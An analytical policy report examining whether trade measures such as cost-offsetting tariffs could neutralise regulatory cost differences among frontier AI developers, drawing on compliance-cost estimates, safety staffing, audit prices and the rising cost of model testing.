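# Whether trade measures can offset regulatory cost differences in frontier AI development

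## The claim that weak AI rules give a cost advantage, and the trade measures meant to remove it

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write, program and answer questions on almost any subject. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the best-known examples. Customers value this breadth, but it also worries governments. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) defines frontier models as highly capable models that could have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety, for example by letting a non-expert design a biological weapon.

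Between 2024 and 2026, the European Union and three American states (California, New York and Illinois) passed laws that require frontier developers to do safety work and disclose it. Companies and politicians object that these laws raise costs for the developers they cover and so favour competitors under weaker rules. A long-standing trade policy response to such complaints is to charge the competitor at the border for what it saved. That might make competition fairer. Whether it would also lead any developer to spend more on safety depends on what the laws demand and what a company gains by avoiding them.

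### What the safety laws require

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the largest models to evaluate them, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents, and protect them against theft and attack. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), explains that the Act words these duties broadly and leaves the detail to a voluntary Code of Practice. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the Code. Meta declined and must show by other means that it complies with the Act. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff, lists what signatories commit to. The most demanding commitment is probably outside testing. A signatory must bring in independent evaluators for each new frontier model, unless the model counts as at least as safe as an earlier one, and the Code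 recommends giving evaluators at least twenty business days with a model before release.

California's SB 53 covers developers who have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Its heavier duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" describing how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, or face a fine of up to $1 million per violation. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

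New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires much the same, with a 72-hour limit for most incident reports and fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. Gluck, in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, points out that neither law names a specific test that a developer must run, so it is unclear how much testing would satisfy them. Illinois's SB 315 generally follows the other two laws, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), a summary by the law firm Skadden, but it adds a yearly audit by an independent third party, starting in 2028. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the audit as the most significant difference among the three laws.

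The EU Act binds any provider whose models reach users in the EU, wherever the provider is based. New York's law applies to models that a company develops, deploys or operates even partly in the state, and SB 53 has no clause confining it to developers based in California. A company that moved its laboratory to another continent to avoid these laws would therefore still have duties under them if it kept its European and New York customers.

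### The case that strict rules push development elsewhere

Regulatory flight is the movement of development or investment to places with weaker rules. Anderljung and colleagues favour regulating frontier AI, but they listed flight among the uncertainties of their proposal because a regime that sent companies to more lenient jurisdictions could be counterproductive. They did not claim to have seen this happen.

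People who make this argument often conflate the fear that a developer will move with the fear that it will stay and lose business to a rival already based elsewhere. American politicians who bring up China usually mean the second. Announcing a Senate hearing in 2025, Senator Ted Cruz said that the way to beat China was to out-innovate it and not to "saddle AI developers with European-style regulations".

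In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) collected claims that regulation hurts competitiveness in order to rebut them. OpenAI told the US government in March 2025 that state AI laws could impose "burdensome compliance requirements" that would hurt the country's competitiveness and security. A few weeks later, it told a British consultation on AI and copyright that companies choose where to train models partly based on "ease of compliance". Google complained that policymakers often ignore the harm misguided regulation does to innovation and national competitiveness. Abiri also quotes Anthropic's warning that American developers might have to relocate overseas, but that warning was about energy supply, so it is weak evidence about safety rules.

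The complainants argue that money spent on safety assessments and paperwork is unavailable for developing models, and that a review lasting months does harm beyond its fees because rivals keep releasing models in the meantime. They add that researchers and investors then drift to wherever the rules are lightest. None of the statements above gives a figure for these effects, and all of the company statements come from submissions asking a government for something.

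*The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation* (Nagrath, 2026), written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, makes a more recent version of the claim. It argues that compliance costs and possible fines under the EU Act could deter American investment in AI and make it harder for the United States to keep its lead over China. But a Chinese developer with European users has the same duties. If the Act does put American firms behind, it is because they are the leading suppliers to Europe, so more of their business falls under it. That difference in exposure is real, but a tariff would have something to offset only if a rival could sell in the same market at a lower cost because it was unregulated.

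Abiri replies that the costs are overstated. He cites IBM's report that common standards for recording the origin of data reduced its time for clearing third-party data by 58 percent. He also cites the British financial regulator's "sandbox", a supervised trial scheme for new products, which cut the time to authorisation by 40 percent. Following the legal scholar Anu Bradford, he attributes Europe's lag in technology more to shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy law and restrictive immigration than to digital regulation. He concedes that badly designed rules do harm. His example is the Dodd-Frank Act, the American banking law passed after the 2008 financial crisis, which raised the banking sector's costs by more than $50 billion a year, with small banks bearing a disproportionate share.

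These examples show that regulation need not be ruinous, but they are weak evidence of what frontier safety rules cost. Neither involves a company training a frontier model. The IBM figure is the company's own account of its data handling, and the sandbox sped up an existing approval process rather than adding a new duty.

Abiri's evidence from China gives mixed support to the claim that weak AI rules give a cost advantage. China has had binding rules on generative AI since 2023, including security assessments before release, so it is not an unregulated rival. Those assessments delayed Baidu's chatbot ERNIE Bot by roughly six months, which is a long time in this industry and the kind of delay developers say they fear. Later Chinese models mostly cleared the process within weeks, once regulators and companies had standardised the paperwork. This suggests that the delay arose largely because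 the procedure was new.

Anderljung and colleagues instead suggested writing the rules to cover the models people in a jurisdiction can use, wherever the developer is based. Users are unlikely to move abroad to use a different model, and companies want to sell to them, so a large market can get developers based elsewhere to follow its rules. Scholars call this the Brussels Effect or the California Effect, after two governments whose rules companies have followed well beyond their borders.

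CSIS doubts that Brussels exported its frontier rules in this way. It says European and American frontier rules are similar because the same companies, academics and civil society groups took part in drafting both. Whatever the cause, if several rich markets require a published safety framework, a risk assessment and measures to reduce the risks, a company saves little by moving from one to another. That leaves the gap between those markets and places that require less, along with some differences within the group. The EU covers more models and more kinds of harm than any of the three states, and Illinois is the only one of the three that requires outside audits.

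Lancieri (2025), in *AI regulation*, argues that governments and companies must trade off the risk of regulatory arbitrage, in which firms pick the most convenient rulebook, against the risk of fragmentation, in which each country has its own. A market that regulates at the point of sale applies its rules to every seller, which prevents much of the arbitrage. But if every market does this with different rules, a developer must satisfy all of them at once. Lancieri expects countries with similar interests to form clubs with common rules, but also expects strong pressure towards isolation.

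### Five trade measures

Where a cost gap remains, a government can turn to trade measures, and the five main ones work quite differently.

In January 2026 the United States placed a 25 percent tariff on imports of certain advanced AI chips not meant for the American technology supply chain, as Mondaq's *Administration Policies On Advanced AI Chips Codified, With Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026) reports. The tariff followed a national-security investigation, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Its exemptions favour chips that support domestic industry, and its rate does not depend on how safely anyone trains a model.

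A border adjustment is a charge on imports that matches a charge or cost borne by domestic producers, often with credit for what the foreign producer has already paid at home. The EU's carbon border charge is the standard example. European factories pay for their carbon emissions, and importers of certain goods must now also pay for the emissions from producing them. C2ES's *Developments in Border Carbon Adjustments in the 119th Congress and Abroad* (2026) describes how the EU collected emissions data from importers from 2023 to 2025 before charging them. Some designs also refund the domestic charge on exports. American Action Forum's *A New U.S. Carbon Tax Proposal* (2025) explains that the Clean Competition Act, an American carbon tax bill, would do this so that domestic firms do not bear the charge on goods they sell abroad.

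A countervailing duty offsets a foreign subsidy. If a government pays its steelmakers $50 for every tonne they export, the importing country can charge a duty of $50 a tonne on that steel. People who call lax regulation a hidden subsidy are comparing it to this kind of payment, although a government that declines to impose a cost pays companies nothing.

An import ban keeps a foreign product out. China has approved no American AI models for use in the country, which has much the same effect. MacCarthy (2026), in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, thinks the United States is moving towards a ban on Chinese models. An export control stops a product or service from leaving the country, or requires a licence for its sale abroad. Under American controls announced in November 2026, data centres anywhere in the world need a US licence to provide large amounts of computing power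 from advanced chips to companies headquartered in China, according to Gulf News' *Trump threatens 'tremendous tax' on US companies building data centres overseas*.

A cost-offsetting tariff, an import duty equal to what a foreign producer saves through weaker rules, is the measure that most closely fits the complaint about AI rules. It is calculated like a countervailing duty, with the saved compliance cost in place of the subsidy.

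### Removing the advantage and changing the rival's conduct

A duty of this kind could be used to remove the price advantage that a rival gains from weak rules, or to get the rival to spend more on safety. Achieving the first aim does not necessarily achieve the second, though politicians tend to speak as if it does.

In a hypothetical case, a domestic developer spends $2 on required safety work for every $100 of service it sells. A foreign rival spends nothing on such work, so it could charge $98 for the same service. A $2 duty on the rival's service makes the prices equal again, which fully meets the first aim. But if the duty applies to everything from the rival's country, regardless of what each company does, it gives the rival no reason to start the safety work. If the rival did the work, it would pay $2 for it and still owe the $2 duty. The rival therefore pays the duty and continues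 as before, and the importing government collects some revenue.

To serve the second aim, a charge has to fall when the rival behaves better. The European carbon charge does this because it is based on the emissions in the goods, so a steelmaker who cuts emissions pays less. Writers on carbon charges separate the two aims more carefully than writers on AI do. BCSE, the Business Council for Sustainable Energy, lists fair competition for domestic industry, encouraging cleaner production, and stopping factories from moving abroad as separate objectives. C2ES records the European Commission's statement that its charge is also intended to encourage emission cuts outside the EU. Brookings (2026) predicts that an American tariff on foreign pollution would push firms to manufacture more cleanly instead of shifting their emissions to other countries. The United States has not adopted such a tariff,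 and the forecast relies on a unit that customs officers on both sides can check, the tonne of carbon dioxide, whereas safety work on AI models has no agreed unit of that kind.

A trade measure can also achieve the second aim without the first. If a government refused entry to models without a safety certificate, foreign developers would have a strong reason to test their models. But a developer that could test more cheaply at home would keep some of its price advantage.

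### Whether anyone has tried it

A search of news and policy sources in late 2026 found no government that had adopted or proposed a tariff tied to AI safety rules. The search was brief and could have missed a little-noticed bill.

The nearest measures have aims other than offsetting regulatory costs. On 20 November 2026 President Donald Trump threatened "a tremendous tax" on American companies that build AI data centres abroad, saying that China would take the data centres. Daly and Cooper (2026), in *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries*, report that he gave no details of enforcement and had not yet told his own officials about the plan. Like the regulatory-flight argument, the threat reflects a fear that development will move abroad, but the tax would apply based on where a company builds, regardless of its safety practices. The American moves against Chinese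 models that MacCarthy describes are based on national security, cybersecurity and alleged theft of AI models.

The measure that comes closest to addressing concerns about dangerous models is an export control. CSIS reports that on 12 June 2026 the US government issued a directive blocking people who are not US citizens from accessing Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, two months after Anthropic restricted Mythos's release because of its reported ability to find software vulnerabilities on its own. The directive restricted access to American models but imposed no charge or safety standard on foreign developers.

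We also found no study of how a safety-linked tariff would affect AI developers. The evidence therefore has to come from the cost of their safety work, economic models of how they compete, and other industries in which governments have used border measures to offset weak rules abroad.

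## How large compliance costs are beside the total cost of frontier development

Compliance cost is the money a developer spends only because a rule requires it. A cost-offsetting tariff would match this amount, so a developer that saves little by avoiding the rules would face only a small tariff.

The closest thing to a direct measurement is an estimate from December 2023, when EU negotiators were still arguing over whether the AI Act should cover general-purpose models. *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), by The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance, estimated what the strictest draft then under discussion would cost a developer. The estimate was 1.34 percent of the investment needed to build a model trained with 10^24 computing operations, and 0.07 percent for a model trained with 10^26. The larger model was hypothetical, since no company had yet trained one of that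 size.

### How The Future Society reached its figures

The first of the estimate's three parts is internal evaluation, for which The Future Society assumed five extra full-time staff working for three months on each model. Three would be legal and operations staff on €200,000 a year. The other two would attack the model to find its weaknesses and would earn €424,906 a year, the highest salary the group found in an Anthropic job advertisement.

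The second part is outside evaluation. The Future Society assumed that independent experts charge $3,000 a day and work ten days a month, for one month on an ordinary model and up to three on the most advanced. It added a flat fee of €30,000 and the cost of the time the developer's staff spend helping the evaluators. It also assumed that some models would fail and need a second evaluation.

The third part is technical documentation and a quality management system, the written procedures and records that show how a company follows the rules. The Future Society adapted figures for this part from the European Commission's 2021 assessment of the Act.

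| | Model at 10^24 operations | Model at 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| Internal evaluation | €362,500 | €644,042 |
| Outside evaluation | €101,162 | €410,201 |
| Documentation and quality management | €360,000 | €360,000 |
| Total compliance cost | about €824,000 | about €1.4 million |
| Investment in the model | €61 million | €1,993 million |
| Compliance share | 1.34% | 0.07% |

The share falls because compliance costs grow much more slowly than investment. The Future Society assumed that spending on chips, other hardware and energy rises in proportion to computation, so the larger model needs about 33 times the investment. Compliance costs rise by only about 70 percent. Internal evaluation takes a third longer for each tenfold increase in computation, and the paperwork costs the same for a model of any size.

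This pattern comes from the assumptions, not from observing any company. If compliance costs had grown as fast as investment, compliance for the larger model would have cost about €27 million instead of €1.4 million. It therefore matters whether testing stays that cheap as models become more capable, and the prices evaluators charge today are more direct evidence of this than a forecast from 2023.

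The Future Society wanted stricter rules and used its result to argue for them. It described its calculations as "back-of-the-envelope" and borrowed some prices from other industries, such as the €8,500 it cites for approving a type of car. It estimated the cost of complying with Article 28b of the draft that the European Parliament adopted in June 2023, and the duties in that article differ from those in the Act and its Code of Practice.

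Two other choices in the estimate matter more for a tariff. The Future Society counted only the work that the draft would add to the testing and filtering leading companies already did. That is the correct way to measure compliance cost for OpenAI or Anthropic, but politicians worry about a rival that does little safety work of its own, and compliance would cost that rival much more. The estimate also leaves out the cost of delay. It counts wages for months of evaluation, but not the sales a company might lose if safety work postpones training or release.

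Another weakness is that The Future Society counted the full purchase price of the chips in each model's investment figure, although a company can use the same chips for later models. Spreading that price over several models would lower each figure and make compliance costs a larger share of it.

### What developers spend now

Counting only the chips for one training run also leaves out the experiments a company runs, the artificial training data it generates and the unreleased models it builds before it trains the model it will sell. Denain and Wu (2026) estimated in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, with 9.6 percent going to final training runs. The shares at two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, were 22.6 and 12.3 percent.

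A developer has to recover all of this from its customers, along with the cost of running its models and paying its staff. A tariff would apply to what customers buy, so compliance costs are better compared with the company's total costs than with the cost of one model.

Epoch AI, the research group that published Denain and Wu's work, estimated Anthropic's 2025 expenses at $9.7 billion and its revenue at $4.5 billion. Of those expenses, $4.1 billion went to computing for research and development, $2.7 billion to computing to serve customers, and $2.9 billion to staff and everything else. Epoch AI worked from press reports of Anthropic's projections and called the results "somewhat speculative".

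These estimates turned out to be low. Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, and CNA's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026) reports from the filing that the company had an operating loss of $8.06 billion in 2025 on revenue of $4.59 billion. That implies operating costs of about $12.65 billion, 30 percent above Epoch AI's figure. Part of the gap may come from depreciation, which the projected loss in the press reports left out.

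Development costs have since grown much faster than any estimate of compliance costs. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic had revenue of $16.29 billion and an operating loss of $693 million, so it spent about $17 billion in six months. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) puts computing costs for the same period at $8.95 billion. The site estimates that at least $5.93 billion of this went on training, research and Anthropic's own use of its models.

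The 2023 estimate is very small compared with these sums. The Future Society put the compliance cost of its largest model at €1.4 million, or about $1.5 million at the exchange rate it used. A company that released ten such models in a year would pay about $15 million, which is 0.12 percent of what Anthropic spent in 2025. At the early 2026 rate of spending, the share would be below 0.05 percent.

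The same compliance bill would take up a larger share of a smaller developer's costs. According to Epoch AI, MiniMax spent $314 million in the first nine months of 2025. A company that spent $400 million a year and released four models would spend a little under 1 percent of its costs on compliance, using The Future Society's lower estimate of the cost per model. A rival of that size that was not subject to the rules would therefore save too little to explain a large difference in price.

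### Higher estimates, and the rules they cover

Critics of AI regulation think official cost estimates are much too low. Rinehart (2025) compared the government's estimates for three American rules with his own in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, written for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank. He produced his estimates by asking the chatbots ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to act as compliance officers and estimate the hours compliance would take.

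Two of the three rules come from California's consumer privacy law. One requires businesses to assess the risks of handling personal information. State economists estimated that this would take 120 hours in the first year, while estimates from Claude and Grok ranged from 400 to 580. The other requires businesses to tell consumers when software makes important decisions about them and to let them opt out. The state's highest estimate for this rule was 360 hours, while those from Claude and Grok ranged from 450 to 730.

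Rinehart's totals run to billions of dollars because these rules cover up to 52,326 ordinary companies of many kinds. In his most extreme case, the second rule costs $210 billion over ten years, an average of about $4 million per company. That is about $400,000 a year, a negligible amount for a frontier developer.

Only Rinehart's third example concerns advanced AI. The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, proposed under President Biden that developers of the largest models report to it every quarter. The bureau expected this to take 5,000 hours a year across all the companies affected, and Rinehart divided that total among fifteen companies to get 333 hours each. Claude estimated 1,140 hours, Grok 380 and ChatGPT 280.

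Rinehart wrote that the chatbots "consistently predicted much higher compliance costs", but ChatGPT's figure for this rule was below the official one, and its ranges for the two privacy rules also began below the official figures. None of the chatbots' estimates came from observing a company do the compliance work, and Rinehart called all the estimates "heroic".

Rinehart's doubts about the official numbers are better supported. Trade groups told the bureau that 5,000 hours was far too low, and one technology executive put the annual cost at between $570,000 and $815,500 per company. Rinehart also cites a 2018 review by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, which found that one agency had underestimated a paperwork burden by as much as $270 million and another had overestimated one by more than 12 million hours.

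Even so, the executive's top figure is less than 0.01 percent of Anthropic's 2025 costs. The reporting rule would have been cheap by any estimate, but it would only have required developers to report on their work, not to do any particular safety testing.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), the think tank that published Nagrath's paper, gives a much larger number. Its *Foreign Regulations Are Undermining Western AI Competitiveness and Benefiting China* reports that Meta devoted 590,000 engineering hours to complying with the EU's Digital Markets Act, equal to 355 engineers working for a year. That law regulates competition on the largest online platforms, not the testing of AI models. ITIF presents the hours as a burden on AI development because Meta also builds frontier models.

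Meta's experience gives some idea of what a demanding EU law can cost a large technology company. If all 355 engineers earned The Future Society's top salary, they would cost about $163 million a year. That would have been 1.3 percent of Anthropic's costs in 2025 and about 0.5 percent at its rate of spending in early 2026. It is unknown whether frontier safety rules would ever require that many engineers. ITIF also counts the fines American companies have paid in Europe, but these are not compliance costs, because a company that obeys the law does not pay them.

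The cost of a rule depends heavily on whether it requires paperwork or changes to the product. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, gives examples of both. According to one study it cites, an average firm spends 1.34 percent of its labour costs on tasks related to regulation. (The Future Society's figure is the same by coincidence.) In nuclear power, quality requirements account for an estimated 23 percent of the cost of concrete and 41 percent of the cost of steel.

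Most duties in the frontier laws so far are closer to the first kind, because they require developers to evaluate, document, publish and report. The EU's security requirements go further. A future law that made developers rebuild their data centres or withhold certain abilities from customers could cost far more than any estimate here.

### What companies spend on safety altogether

Safety spending includes testing, safety research, safeguards and security, whether or not a rule requires them. It should be larger than compliance cost, because companies also do this work to avoid harmful accidents and lawsuits, and to satisfy business customers who want products they can trust. Anthropic has a legal reason too. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed to sell shares, states that as a public benefit corporation the company must balance its stockholders' financial interests against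 the responsible development of AI.

Frontier development costs more in total than compliance does, but how much more is hard to establish because companies rarely separate safety spending from their other spending. Tom's Hardware lists the three main costs in Anthropic's filing as serving customers, research and development, and sales and marketing. Safety research presumably falls under research and development, along with the far larger expense of training models.

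Headcounts give a rough idea of the proportion. In March 2026 the columnist Parmy Olson asked OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI how many people they employed on safety. They declined to answer, so she turned to Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm. Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* reports that the firm searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles, and identified 373 people working full time on safety among more than 11,000 employees. That is about 3.4 percent.

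Glass.ai counted generously in some ways, including safety fellows on temporary contracts and people who had taken part in bug bounties (rewards for reporting flaws), but it missed anyone whose online profile did not mention safety. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all objected that the numbers were too low. Glass.ai found 119 safety staff at Anthropic, which replied that this figure "materially understates" how many of its people work on reducing risks, and that safety was part of the work of all its key teams. None of the three companies gave its own number.

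At The Future Society's top salary, 119 people would cost about $55 million a year, or 0.4 percent of Anthropic's 2025 spending. That excludes the computing power they use, which may cost more than their pay. If safety took 3.4 percent of Anthropic's budget, the same as its share of the four companies' staff, it would cost about $430 million. Anthropic disputes the headcount behind both estimates, so the true amount could fall outside this range, but both are well above the $15 million that ten models would cost at The Future Society's price.

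*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) used a language model to sort 59 research posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from Google DeepMind by their titles. Safety's share of publications rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at Google DeepMind and fell steadily at Anthropic, though Anthropic may just have begun to publish more about its products. These shares are a poor measure of spending, because a blog post may represent a week's work or a year's. But they do suggest that safety's share of a company's work can change considerably without any change in the law.

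### Why automation may lower the cost

Most of these estimates assume that people do the compliance work. The Institute for Law & AI paper, written by two people who usually disagree about how strictly to regulate AI, argues that AI systems will increasingly do this work at much lower cost. They would test other AI systems for safety, watch for incidents, write the reports a law requires and correspond with regulators. Some developers already use models to search for weaknesses in other models.

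Some evidence suggests that AI is already doing more of the work at frontier companies. Claude wrote 90 percent of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September 2026, according to Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026). Anthropic used this figure to impress investors, and writing code differs from judging whether a model is safe. But if engineers can make the same changes in fewer hours, meeting a requirement like the one that occupied 355 people at Meta should take fewer people.

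Some costs would remain. A law may require human judgement, such as when biology experts question a model to see whether it would help someone make a weapon. Data centres would still need guards. Faster machines also cannot shorten a waiting period, such as the twenty business days that the EU's Code recommends giving outside evaluators. As spending on wages and paperwork falls, delay will probably make up a larger share of the remaining cost.

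The paper also proposes using falling costs in the design of a law, so that a safety rule would take effect only once an automated tool can check compliance accurately and below a set price, for example $10,000 per model. This would spare small companies a heavy early burden. The paper concedes that a model could become able to help build a weapon before anyone has built a tool to test for it.

If automation makes compliance cheaper, a foreign rival saves less by avoiding it, which weakens the case for a tariff. This holds only if the rules stay the same, and governments may respond to cheaper testing by requiring more of it.

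### A range for the compliance share

No published study gives the share of a frontier developer's 2026 costs that goes to compliance. The figures below are therefore rough judgements based on the evidence in this section. They use annual costs of $34 billion, twice what Anthropic spent in the first half of 2026.

| Case | What it assumes | Yearly cost | Share of total costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Ten new models a year at The Future Society's highest price | $15 million | 0.04% |
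| Middle | As many engineers as Meta assigned to the Digital Markets Act | $163 million | 0.5% |
| High | A developer with no safety work must match the 3.4 percent of staff that Glass.ai found, and spend in proportion | about $1 billion | 3% |

Under current laws, a large developer that already tests its models probably falls between the low and middle cases. The high case applies to a rival that would do no safety work unless a government required it. For a company the size of MiniMax, compliance would be a larger share of total cost than the low case shows, perhaps close to 1 percent.

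None of the three includes delay, which may be the largest cost. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) notes that Anthropic postponed training a powerful new model because of security concerns. No estimate of compliance costs would include what that delay cost the company.

Compliance can be a small share of costs but a larger share of profit. Tully (2026) calculates in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* that Anthropic made an adjusted operating profit of $1.62 billion in the first half of 2026, before employees' share awards and some other non-cash expenses. Over those six months, compliance would have cost about $85 million at the middle share, or 5 percent of that profit, and about $510 million at the high share, or nearly a third.

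## What safety testing costs in money and in time

Testing cost is the money a developer spends on testing what a model can do and how safe it is, whether or not a rule requires the tests. The Future Society's estimate of compliance costs was low partly because it assumed that testing costs grow slowly as models get larger. Auditors' prices in 2026 fit that assumption, but the cost of computing for tests has risen much faster. Neither includes the cost of waiting for test results, and for a large developer, one day's wait can cost more than an outside audit.

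### Staff, computing and volunteers

A developer needs staff to design tests, try to make the model misbehave and explain the results. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes a demanding form of this explanation called a safety case, in which a developer argues step by step, with evidence for each claim, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Nuclear and rail regulators must approve a safety case before they grant a licence. In the paper's sketch of a safety case for an AI model, the developer has to show that the model has less than a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths.

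Buhl and colleagues expect safety cases to add two costs. Every developer would pay to write the documents, although templates could make this cheaper. Developers with poor risk management would also pay to improve it.

Computing costs vary greatly with the kind of test. *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026), a study of how steadily models apply rules in high-stakes decisions, put 16,564 short questions to eight mostly small models for $5.35 in total, or about 0.03 cents per question.

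Tests in which the model works as an agent, taking many steps towards a goal, cost far more. *FutureSim* (2026) replays world events to see how well agents adapt to them. A single run cost about $50 with one Chinese model and $150 with another, plus up to $50 for marking the answers. The researchers ran GPT 5.5 and Opus 4.6, then leading American models, through subscriptions at about $220 a month, because they thought paying per use might cost ten times as much.

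*AutoformBench* (2026) tests whether models can translate advanced mathematics into a language a computer can check. Running nine models on 341 tasks each cost $125,606. Each attempt cost about $41, more than 100,000 times the price of one of the short questions.

On the mathematics benchmark, failed attempts used 61.8 percent of the money. The models averaged 337 steps and about $56 per attempt on the 59 tasks that none of them solved. This matters for safety testing because a developer that wants to show its model cannot break into a power company's network hopes every attempt will fail, so it would mostly be paying for expensive runs like these.

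Some tests also need human volunteers. To learn whether a model would help a non-expert make a weapon, researchers can give one group the model and another group only the internet, and compare how far each gets. The cost depends mainly on how many people take part and for how long. Paying 100 volunteers for 40 hours each at $40 an hour, all assumed figures, would cost $160,000. The laboratory and supervisors would cost extra, and better chips would not reduce any of these costs.

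### What outside auditors charge

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) has the most useful prices for outside work. It proposes four levels of audit, each of which would give the public more reason to trust the result than the one before.

At the lightest level of auditing, an auditor spends between a few weeks and a few months on a single AI system. It runs its own tests for dangerous abilities, reads some internal documents and takes most of the company's statements on trust. The auditor might find no sign that the system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack, but would probably miss an undisclosed model or a deliberate lie.

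A second-level audit takes months and covers the company's practices as well as its models. Auditors repeat some of the company's own tests, interview staff in several departments and check that the model they examined is the one customers receive. At the third level, auditors stay for years and may look at anything. The fourth level uses unannounced inspections and checks on the chips to catch a company that is trying to deceive the auditors. Brundage and colleagues think governments may need the fourth level to verify an agreement between the United States and China. They consider the third level very difficult today and the fourth infeasible.

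The table compares their prices with Anthropic's costs, which were about $12.65 billion in 2025 and ran at about $34 billion a year in early 2026. It uses $5 million for the two highest levels, which they price at "several million."

| Level of audit | Estimated price | Share of 2025 costs | Share at the early 2026 rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lightest | $300,000 to $600,000 | 0.002% to 0.005% | 0.001% to 0.002% |
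| Second | about $1 million or more | 0.008% | 0.003% |
| Third and fourth | several million dollars a year | 0.04% | 0.015% |

Brundage and colleagues call these loose estimates "with very high uncertainty", and the prices depend on how much the auditor examines. It is unclear whether the prices include the developer's own staff time, which Brundage and colleagues expect to rise at the higher levels. Several of them work for organisations that evaluate AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, so they are well placed to know what this work costs, but they also have an interest in making audits sound affordable.

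Even if the most demanding audits cost ten times the assumed $5 million, they would take up only 0.4 percent of Anthropic's 2025 costs. The price for the lightest level of audit is close to The Future Society's 2023 figure of about €410,000 for outside evaluation of the largest model it considered.

Laws often leave unclear how much auditing they require. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, note that the EU's Code of Practice calls for developers to give evaluators "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term. They propose three levels of access. Evaluators at the lowest level can only put questions to the model and receive very little information about it, while those at the highest can examine its inner workings and receive comprehensive information. They believe all three levels correspond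 to standards in the Code. If so, the same wording could lead one company to buy a few weeks of testing and another a much longer investigation.

Charnock and colleagues also report that evaluators often get little time and limited access, which can make their work less rigorous. Current spending on outside testing may therefore understate what thorough testing would cost.

### Whether testing grows faster than training

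Small costs can become large if they grow quickly enough. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) calculated what it cost to run AI models on three benchmarks, or standard sets of test problems, between April 2024 and November 2025. The benchmarks cover advanced science, competition mathematics and software repairs.

The price of reaching a given score fell five- to tenfold each year, while the price of running the best model available rose three- to eighteenfold. Both can happen at once because the best models have become larger and do much more computing before they answer. If computing becomes ten times cheaper but a slightly better score takes a hundred times as much of it, the best score costs ten times more.

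As prices fall, ordinary customers can wait a year and buy the same ability for much less, but safety testers cannot wait because they need to test the new model, whose dangers are still unknown.

The range of three- to eighteenfold is wide partly because each benchmark had only five to seven record-setting models. Gundlach and colleagues found that across all models, not only the best, the cost of running a benchmark had stayed level or risen. The average cost for the software benchmark barely changed, although some models cost thousands of dollars to run on it. Gundlach and colleagues did not analyse newer tests of agents, which they describe as becoming prohibitively expensive.

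Newer safety tests cost more because their tasks are longer. An AI agent usually rereads its earlier work before each new step, so doubling the number of steps can more than double the cost. As models become able to work for hours without help, testers need hours-long tasks to find their limits.

Testers need to repeat tests to detect rare failures, which raises the cost further. A model may behave well 99 times and badly the next. If a tester sees no failures in n independent runs, they can be 95 percent confident that the true failure rate is below about 3/n. To show at that confidence level that a failure happens less than once in 1,000 runs, a tester therefore needs about 3,000 runs without a failure.

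Doing 3,000 runs would cost about a dollar at the price of the short questions in *The Paradox of Robustness* and about $123,000 at the average price in *AutoformBench*. At the *AutoformBench* price, showing that a particular failure happens less than once in 10,000 runs would cost $1.2 million, more than Brundage and colleagues' starting price for a second-level audit. A developer worried about twenty different failures might pay for this twenty times, although a single run can sometimes test for several of them.

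Gundlach and colleagues counted each benchmark as if it had been run once, so repeated runs add to the growth they measured. Epoch AI, which supplied much of their data, ran many models eight to sixteen times.

Training has become more expensive too. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) cites Epoch AI's estimates that training cost $50,000 for OpenAI's GPT-2, $2.1 million for GPT-3 and $41 million for GPT-4. Epoch AI also estimates that the cost of hardware and energy for a frontier model's final training run has grown by a factor of 3.5 each year since 2020, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026). Anthropic's total computing costs have grown at a similar pace, rising by a factor of 3.8 from $2.33 billion in the first half of 2025 to $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026, according to The Indian Express.

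If the cost of computing for tests grows threefold a year, it will rise slightly more slowly than training costs. If it grows eighteenfold, it will increase about fivefold a year relative to training costs. At that rate, a testing cost that started at 0.1 percent of training costs would reach 1 percent in about seventeen months and equal them in a little over four years.

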